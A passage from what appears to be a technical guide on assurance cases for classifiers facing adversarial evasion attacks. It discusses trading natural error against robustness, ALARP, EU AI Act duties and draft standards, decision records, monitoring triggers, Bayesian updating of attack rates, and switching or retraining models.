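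In one case study, adversarial training made the classifier more reliable for a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipes and other equipment. In the other, which used a real ground vehicle that recognised five kinds of traffic sign, adversarial training lowered mean average precision (a measure of detection accuracy between 0 and 1) from 0.98 to about 0.81. Dong and colleagues concluded that training that reduces accuracy this much can make a vehicle less reliable overall. An engineer who used adversarial training to support a security claim for the ground vehicle would have weakened its safety claim.

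The model assumes that every point in a cell is equally likely, so it covers only random changes. Like probabilistic robustness, λ therefore can't replace the adversarial error a in the cost rule. It can improve the estimate of the natural error e, because real inputs contain noise that a clean test set may lack. That estimate depends on accurate data about how common different inputs are. Developers often collect training images in equal numbers per class, which rarely matches how often each class appears in use.

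### Reducing risk as far as reasonably practicable

In the UK, operators of hazardous systems generally have to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Since Edwards v National Coal Board in 1949, the courts have expected operators to adopt a safety measure unless its cost and the effort involved are grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

The gross disproportion test is stricter than the cost rule. If the lender replaced MixedNUTS with the large network, it would make about 1,510 more natural errors per 100,000 documents and prevent about six successful attacks, which together do as much harm as 640 natural errors. The added errors would do 2.4 times as much harm as the prevented attacks. That is enough to reject the large network under the cost rule, but if the attacks endangered people, a regulator might not consider a factor of 2.4 grossly disproportionate.

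ALARP also treats costs and risks separately, and natural errors can be either. A rejected document is mostly a nuisance, but a misread medical scan can injure a patient. Natural errors that injure people count as risk, so it would make no sense to require gross disproportion before choosing a model that makes fewer of them. The operator should find the model with the least total harm, then consider whether reducing that harm further would take a disproportionate amount of money or effort.

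Other tests rely on comparison. Dong and colleagues describe a French railway rule that a new system must be at least as safe as comparable existing ones, and they suggest human performance as a promising standard for many AI systems. Hawkins and colleagues give an example from eye clinics, where a network classified 13 urgent referrals as routine and one specialist misclassified 20 in the same way. Such a standard can set a limit on natural error, but it is less useful for attacks, because an altered image that a network misclassifies may not affect a person at all.

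### Articles 9 and 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on providers of high-risk systems. Examples in the European Commission's guide to the law, *AI Act*, include credit scoring for loans, safety components in transport and AI used in robot-assisted surgery.

Article 9 requires a risk management system that runs throughout the AI system's life. The provider must reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, and judge the remaining risk acceptable both for each hazard and overall. It must test the system against metrics and thresholds set beforehand, which is another reason for the lender to set its limits before seeing results. The provider must also consider how the Act's requirements interact and strike an appropriate balance in meeting them.

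Under Article 15 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must achieve appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use and protect the system against attempts to exploit its weaknesses, including adversarial examples. Because the article requires both accuracy and cybersecurity, a provider can't neglect one to achieve the other. An assurance case with a top-level claim about combined risk is a natural way to show how the provider balanced them, though the Act doesn't prescribe that format.

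Lawmakers postponed these duties in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late, according to a timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* updated in October 2026. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products covered by Annex I.

Under the Act, a provider who follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the matching requirements. By October 2026, only the standard on quality management had appeared. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) had set a target of the end of 2026 for the standards that support the Act. The draft on accuracy and robustness will miss that target, since its German edition, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), is dated January 2027.

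CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (draft, May 2026) requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but gives no acceptable levels. A provider choosing an operating point therefore has to defend its own limits. The draft also defines risk by both the probability and the severity of harm, so a rating of an attack's feasibility probably won't be enough by itself.

The second, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), covers cybersecurity. It includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to evasion attacks, and requirements for adversarial testing that cover acceptance criteria and attackers' knowledge. If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, the provider can use another measure if it justifies the substitute in its technical documentation. A provider that keeps an ordinary model and relies on access controls would be wise to write that justification even if the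 final text doesn't require it. Both drafts may change before they become standards.

### The decision record

A diagram of claims leaves out most of the detail that a reviewer needs. The organisation should keep a decision record alongside it, containing:

- the exact model, settings, thresholds and software version in use
- the intended use, the attackers considered, their access to the model and the perturbation budget in practical terms
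- e and a for every candidate, with the test data, the attacks and the variation between training runs
- the range for p, how the organisation obtained it and what share of attacks its auditors recognise
- the cost of each kind of error, who bears it, who set the figure and when
- the limits on each kind of error, with the date on which the organisation set them
- the decision rule, such as lowest expected cost or smallest maximum regret, and the reason for using it
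- the alternatives rejected, including access controls and the best ordinary model
- the values of p, k and a at which another option would become better
- every defeater, with the answer to it or the name of the person who accepted it
- who made the decision, who checked it and what would cause the organisation to reopen it

Much of this will already exist in the development log and in test reports. The drawbacks and the rejected alternatives are most likely to be missing, because people often settle these matters in meetings, and they are also the hardest to reconstruct later. A new manager who finds that the classifier rejects 5% of honest documents can't tell whether that was a mistake or an accepted consequence of stopping forgers, and may undo a sound decision without realising it.

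### The worry about false precision

Critics can fairly object that numbers make guesses look like measurements. On an artificial task, Dong and colleagues estimated λ at 0.4891%, with an upper confidence bound of 0.4899%. A reviewer who saw only the bound would think the error rate was known to three digits, but the same classifier got 1.8% of test points wrong, nearly four times the bound. The bound covers only sampling uncertainty and takes the method's assumptions for granted. For instance, in cells without any data, the method treats the classifier's own majority answer as the true label, so it doesn't count a mistake that fills such a cell.

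The lender's case has the same weakness. Its interval for the attack rate, 0.11% to 0.22%, accounts for sampling error but not for forgeries the auditors missed. Its cost ratio combines accounting records with an opinion about what an applicant's time is worth.

As with feasibility ratings, leaving the numbers out wouldn't remove these judgements. It would only make disagreements about them harder to see.

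The lender also only needs to show that k lies between 55 and 170, not that it is exactly 100. People can debate that range using fraud losses and complaints from applicants. The lender can round its figures and label each one as measured, estimated or judged. The top claim doesn't need to include the expected cost of 0.096 per document.

That reply works when the plausible range is narrower than the range in which the choice holds. For a language model that might help someone cause a catastrophe, k is too uncertain for the reply to work. The developer should then say openly that the choice depends on a judgement about catastrophic harm, and name the people who made that judgement. Reviewers should also not spend all their time on the arithmetic. In the lender's case, the questions most likely to overturn the choice are whether forgers use other methods and whether a bank login would work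 better, and more precise estimates of e or a would not help to answer them.

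## Monitoring the choice and reopening it

A good operating point can become a bad one even if the classifier stays the same. Attacks may become more common or more effective, and a new use may make mistakes more harmful. Researchers may also publish a model that makes fewer errors both with and without an attack. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends similar triggers for reassessing the safety of advanced AI models, including model updates, wider deployment and new intelligence about threats. A safety case "degrades silently" without a way to keep it valid, because the document still looks complete.

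### Triggers, owners and deadlines

*R-BED* (2026), a proposed method for keeping AI evaluations up to date, requires each monitored signal to have a threshold, an owner, a schedule and a planned response. It also calls for evidence that the signal will arrive before the harm does. The table shows how the online lender could meet these criteria for MixedNUTS. The thresholds follow from its assurance case, and the owners and deadlines are examples.

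| Change | How the lender would notice | Trigger | Owner | Decision due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks become more common | Random audits, pooled over the latest 25,000 documents | 65 or more attacks | Head of fraud | Within a week |
| Someone finds a stronger attack | Quarterly tests, plus a test of each relevant new attack | More than 33% of attacks succeed | Head of security | Within two weeks |
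| The cost of mistakes changes | Fraud losses, complaints and plans for new uses | k below 55 or above 170 | The person who approved k | Before the new use starts |
| A better model appears | Quarterly tests of new models | Expected cost below 0.086 per document, with both limits met | Head of machine learning | At the next quarterly review |

The lender allows at most 100 successful attacks per 100,000 documents. About 30% of attacks on MixedNUTS succeed, so the lender can tolerate an attack rate of up to 0.33%. If an audit finds 65 attacks, the estimated rate is 0.26%, but the 95% interval reaches 0.33%. Under *R-BED*, a claim about a rate counts as supported only if the upper bound is within the limit, so the lender should reopen the choice at 65 attacks instead of waiting for 83, when the estimate itself would reach 0.33%.

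The last threshold is a tenth below MixedNUTS's expected cost, since a smaller saving might not pay for testing and installing a new model.

An authorisation should also expire on a fixed date, in case nobody notices a trigger. For the most serious risks, *R-BED* suggests daily checks of the signals, weekly human reviews, monthly tests of the controls and a new authorisation at least every 90 days. These intervals are illustrative defaults, and nobody has yet tested whether the method reduces harm.

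### Updating the attack rate after an audit

An organisation can use Bayes' rule to combine a new audit with what it already believed. It can describe its belief about p by a beta distribution, written Beta(α, β), which has a mean of α/(α + β). If auditors then find x attacks in n inputs, the distribution becomes

Beta(α + x, β + n − x)

Suppose the operator of the gesture-controlled robot sets k to 100 and starts with Beta(1, 999), which has a mean of 0.1%. Auditors check 10,000 random images and find 40 attacks. The result is Beta(41, 10,959), with a mean of 41/11,000, or about 0.37%. For ResNet-50, the break-even rate between ordinary training and training at ε = 4 is

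p* = 24.9 / (24.9 + 100 × 74.7) = 0.33%

The cheapest network therefore changes from ε = 0 to ε = 4.

| Training budget ε | Expected cost per image before the audit | Expected cost per image after the audit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.163 | 0.429 |
| 2 | 0.284 | 0.406 |
| 4 | 0.337 | 0.399 |

The operator could have worked out in advance that 36 attacks would be enough to reopen the choice. But the case for ε = 4 is fairly weak. The true rate still has about a one in four chance of being below 0.33%, and switching lowers the expected cost by only 7%. The robust accuracies were also measured on easier images than the natural errors were. If attacks on the ε = 4 network really succeeded 31.4% of the time, the ε = 2 network would have the lowest expected cost.

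The result also depends on how much weight the operator gives to older evidence. Beta(10, 9,990) has the same 0.1% mean as Beta(1, 999) but represents ten times as much data. After the same audit its mean is 0.25%, and the operator would keep the ordinary network. That would be a mistake if the older data came from a time when attackers behaved differently. To discount that data, the operator can divide both parameters by ten before adding the new results, which gives Beta(1, 999). The operator should fix this discount before seeing the audit, because a discount chosen afterward could be set to produce either answer.

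The number of images to audit each day should depend partly on how much harm a slow response would do. If attackers suddenly began altering 1% of images, the mean would typically pass the break-even rate after about 350 audited images, which takes a week at 50 images a day. If the robot processes 10,000 images a day, keeping the ordinary network for that week would do as much extra harm as 35,000 natural errors. Auditing 200 images a day would shorten the delay to less than two days.

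### Why attacks are hard to see

Monitoring is most likely to miss the attacks that do the most harm, because when an evasion attack succeeds, the classifier accepts the input and raises no alarm. If the lender's staff looked only at rejected documents, they would never see a forgery with an ordinary model that every attack defeats. After a switch to MixedNUTS, they would see about 70 of every 100, and a manager might wrongly conclude that the new model had attracted forgers. A fall in rejected forgeries is also ambiguous, because forgers may have given up or found an attack that works.

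Correct labels also arrive late. The lender may not discover a fraud until the borrower has missed several payments, so last month's loans look safer than they are. If a fifth of frauds are normally discovered within a month, ten confirmed frauds among last month's loans suggest a total of about 50. This correction is imprecise when the count is small, and it fails if new forgers delay discovery by making the first few payments.

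Random audits are the best way to estimate p because they include inputs that the classifier accepted. *R-BED* reserves part of the monitoring budget for audits chosen regardless of where the team expects trouble. If nobody monitors a possible route of attack, a lack of reports from it doesn't show how large the risk is.

An organisation can test both its auditors and its live system by secretly sending them attacked inputs, called canaries. If auditors recognise 48 of 60 canaries, they probably miss about a fifth of attacks, so the robot's images, in which they found 40 attacks, probably contained about 50. Canaries don't measure how often real attackers appear. The organisation also has to count how often reviewers reject good inputs, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every canary.

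Incident reports from customers, investigators and other companies can reveal attack methods that nobody thought to plant. They also show how much harm successful attacks do, which helps the organisation update k. But people report only the attacks they discover, so the number of reported incidents is a lower bound on the number of attacks.

### How quickly attack rates changed in autumn 2026

An estimate of attack likelihood can quickly go out of date. *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October 2026, compared with fewer than 200 a month from April to June. There were 303 in September, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). The daily average rose about fivefold, from 10 in September to 52 in the first 16 days of October.

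Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, and that none of the weaknesses being exploited were new (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

These are general cyberattacks, and neither source measures evasion of classifiers, so an organisation can't use them to estimate p. But it can reasonably bring its next audit forward in response to such news. If attacks on the gesture-controlled robot rose as fast as the Japanese reports did, p would go from 0.1% to 0.5% in a month and pass the break-even rate. An operator who reviewed the choice once a year could miss this for most of the year.

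The Japanese figures may exaggerate the speed of the change. Companies must report a breach within three to five days of discovering it, so an October report may concern an earlier attack. One attack on a cloud provider can also lead to reports from many of its customers.

Official warnings can also lag behind events. On 3 November, experts had not yet observed a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered software flaws, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Three weeks later, the agency dated the rise in AI-assisted attacks to September. The two statements may not refer to exactly the same attacks, but an organisation that waited for official confirmation could have responded two months late.

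### Tying the assurance case to live data

A dynamic assurance case links its claims to measurements from the system in use, so a bad result reopens the claims that depend on it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) explains why this matters more for AI than for aircraft software, which stays unchanged after certification. Developers keep retraining AI systems and giving them new data and tools, and each change can invalidate earlier tests.

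The links are called safety performance indicators, and UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires them. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) describes an indicator as a metric with a threshold and an exposure, the amount of use over which to measure it. To support the claim that few attacks succeed, the lender could use the number of attacks that auditors find as the metric, with a threshold of 65 and an exposure of 25,000 documents.

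Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as confirmed frauds. Leading indicators give earlier warning, for example by counting attacks that succeed against the model in tests. UL 4600 doesn't allow developers to rely on lagging indicators alone.

Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* that a violated indicator means its claim is false, but the claim can also be false while the indicator is satisfied. They propose a second set of indicators to check the first. One of these raises an alarm if the system causes a loss without any warning from a lower-level indicator. If the lender suffers a large fraud while its audits look normal, it should therefore investigate the audits as well as the fraud.

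An indicator updated by adding new counts to old ones can be slow to respond. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) describes a simulated test of a traffic cone detector that began with 2,334 detected cones and 106 missed ones. If the detector then missed ten in a row, adding those to the count would lower its estimated detection rate by only 0.4 percentage points. Their method instead reduces confidence in the claim as soon as misses exceed a threshold, and rebuilds it gradually while the detector performs well.

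This is a sensible way to decide when to call a review, but the reduced confidence shouldn't go into the cost rule. The rule should use the best estimate of p, because a deliberately pessimistic estimate would make robust models look better than they are.

### Retraining or switching a setting

Once a trigger has reopened the choice, the organisation may need to change the balance between clean and robust accuracy quickly. *Once-for-All Adversarial Training* (2020) introduced a network that lets an operator adjust this balance during use by changing a numeric input. Hou and Liu's multi-level model works similarly.

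MixedNUTS has a dial of a different kind. *MixedNUTS* (2024) combines the probabilities from a standard classifier g and a robust classifier h:

(1 − α)·g(x) + α·h(x)

Changing α, the weight on the robust classifier, requires no training, but only part of its range is useful against strong attackers. If an attacker makes the standard classifier certain of a wrong answer, that answer gets a weight of at least 1 − α, while the right answer gets at most α from the robust classifier. The combined classifier therefore always chooses the wrong answer when α is below one half.

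Sharing one network among many settings can also make it perform worse at each of them. In *SOLAR*, Tareen, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained networks whose robustness and size an operator can adjust. When they gave each size its own final layer instead of a shared one, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by up to 4.71% and robust accuracy by up to 7.71%. They tested robustness with a seven-step PGD attack, so these networks need a stronger test before anyone relies on them.

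An organisation can switch settings in moments, but only if it has already tested the new one. Each setting needs its own measurements of e and a, under an attack designed for that setting. Retraining a network takes days or weeks, and the retrained network then needs the same tests. Under the default rules in *R-BED*, a major change to the model invalidates any evidence that depends critically on it, including the measurements of e and a. The audit of p depends less directly on the model, but the organisation should repeat it too, because attackers may react to the change.

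Suppose retraining and testing take three weeks and the robot processes 10,000 images a day. If p has risen to 0.37%, keeping the ordinary network for that time does as much extra harm as about 6,400 natural errors. If p has risen to 1%, the extra harm equals that of about 105,000 natural errors. Retraining and testing faster therefore prevents much more harm when p has risen a lot.

The operator could get the same speed without a tunable model by keeping the ε = 4 network, already trained during the original search, tested and ready to install. This avoids the accuracy loss that a tunable network may bring in quiet periods. At its least robust setting, Hou and Liu's tunable network has a natural error rate on CIFAR-10 that is 1.24 points higher than an ordinary ResNet-18's. A tunable network makes more sense when the operator needs many settings or can't store several models on the device.

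An operator could go further and let the system choose its own setting. Schneider, Reich and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems*, propose that machines continuously assess their situation and adapt to it, instead of always assuming the worst case. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, do part of this for a self-parking car by recalculating confidence in its object detector from conditions such as fog, lighting and speed. Adapting works less well against attackers, who can wait until the system switches to a less robust setting. They could also send a burst of obvious attacks to force the classifier into its robust setting, where it makes more mistakes on everyone else's inputs.

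### Loosening a defence because it worked

A long period without attacks is the hardest trigger to interpret, because the robust model may be deterring attackers. The organisation should therefore keep a separate estimate of p for each model it has used. For the lender, the best ordinary model is cheaper than MixedNUTS only if, with the ordinary model in place, forgers would attack fewer than 0.06% of documents.

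Denney and Pai call the gradual loosening of safeguards practical drift, and illustrate it with invented figures for an aircraft that steers itself along a runway. A safeguard that switches off a faulty vision system worked in 24 of 32 flight tests. The operator later let the aircraft stray further before the safeguard acted, to get more aircraft through. In 4 of the next 10 runs, the safeguard failed to act as originally specified, and the estimated chance of leaving the runway rose by 49%. The aircraft stayed in the same broad risk category, so the change looked acceptable. When the operator relaxed emergency braking as well, the chance rose to 15 times its original value, above the approved limit, although there might still have been no accident.

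Small random trials can mislead too. Suppose the lender sends a random 2% of documents to the ordinary model to see whether forgers return. A forger's chance of success rises only from 30.3% to 31.7%, so few would notice or change their behaviour. If the lender then used the ordinary model for all documents, the chance would rise to 100%. A better trial would use the ordinary model for every application for one type of small loan, for long enough that forgers find out. The lender could cap its losses in advance and restore MixedNUTS at the end unless the head of fraud approved keeping the ordinary model.
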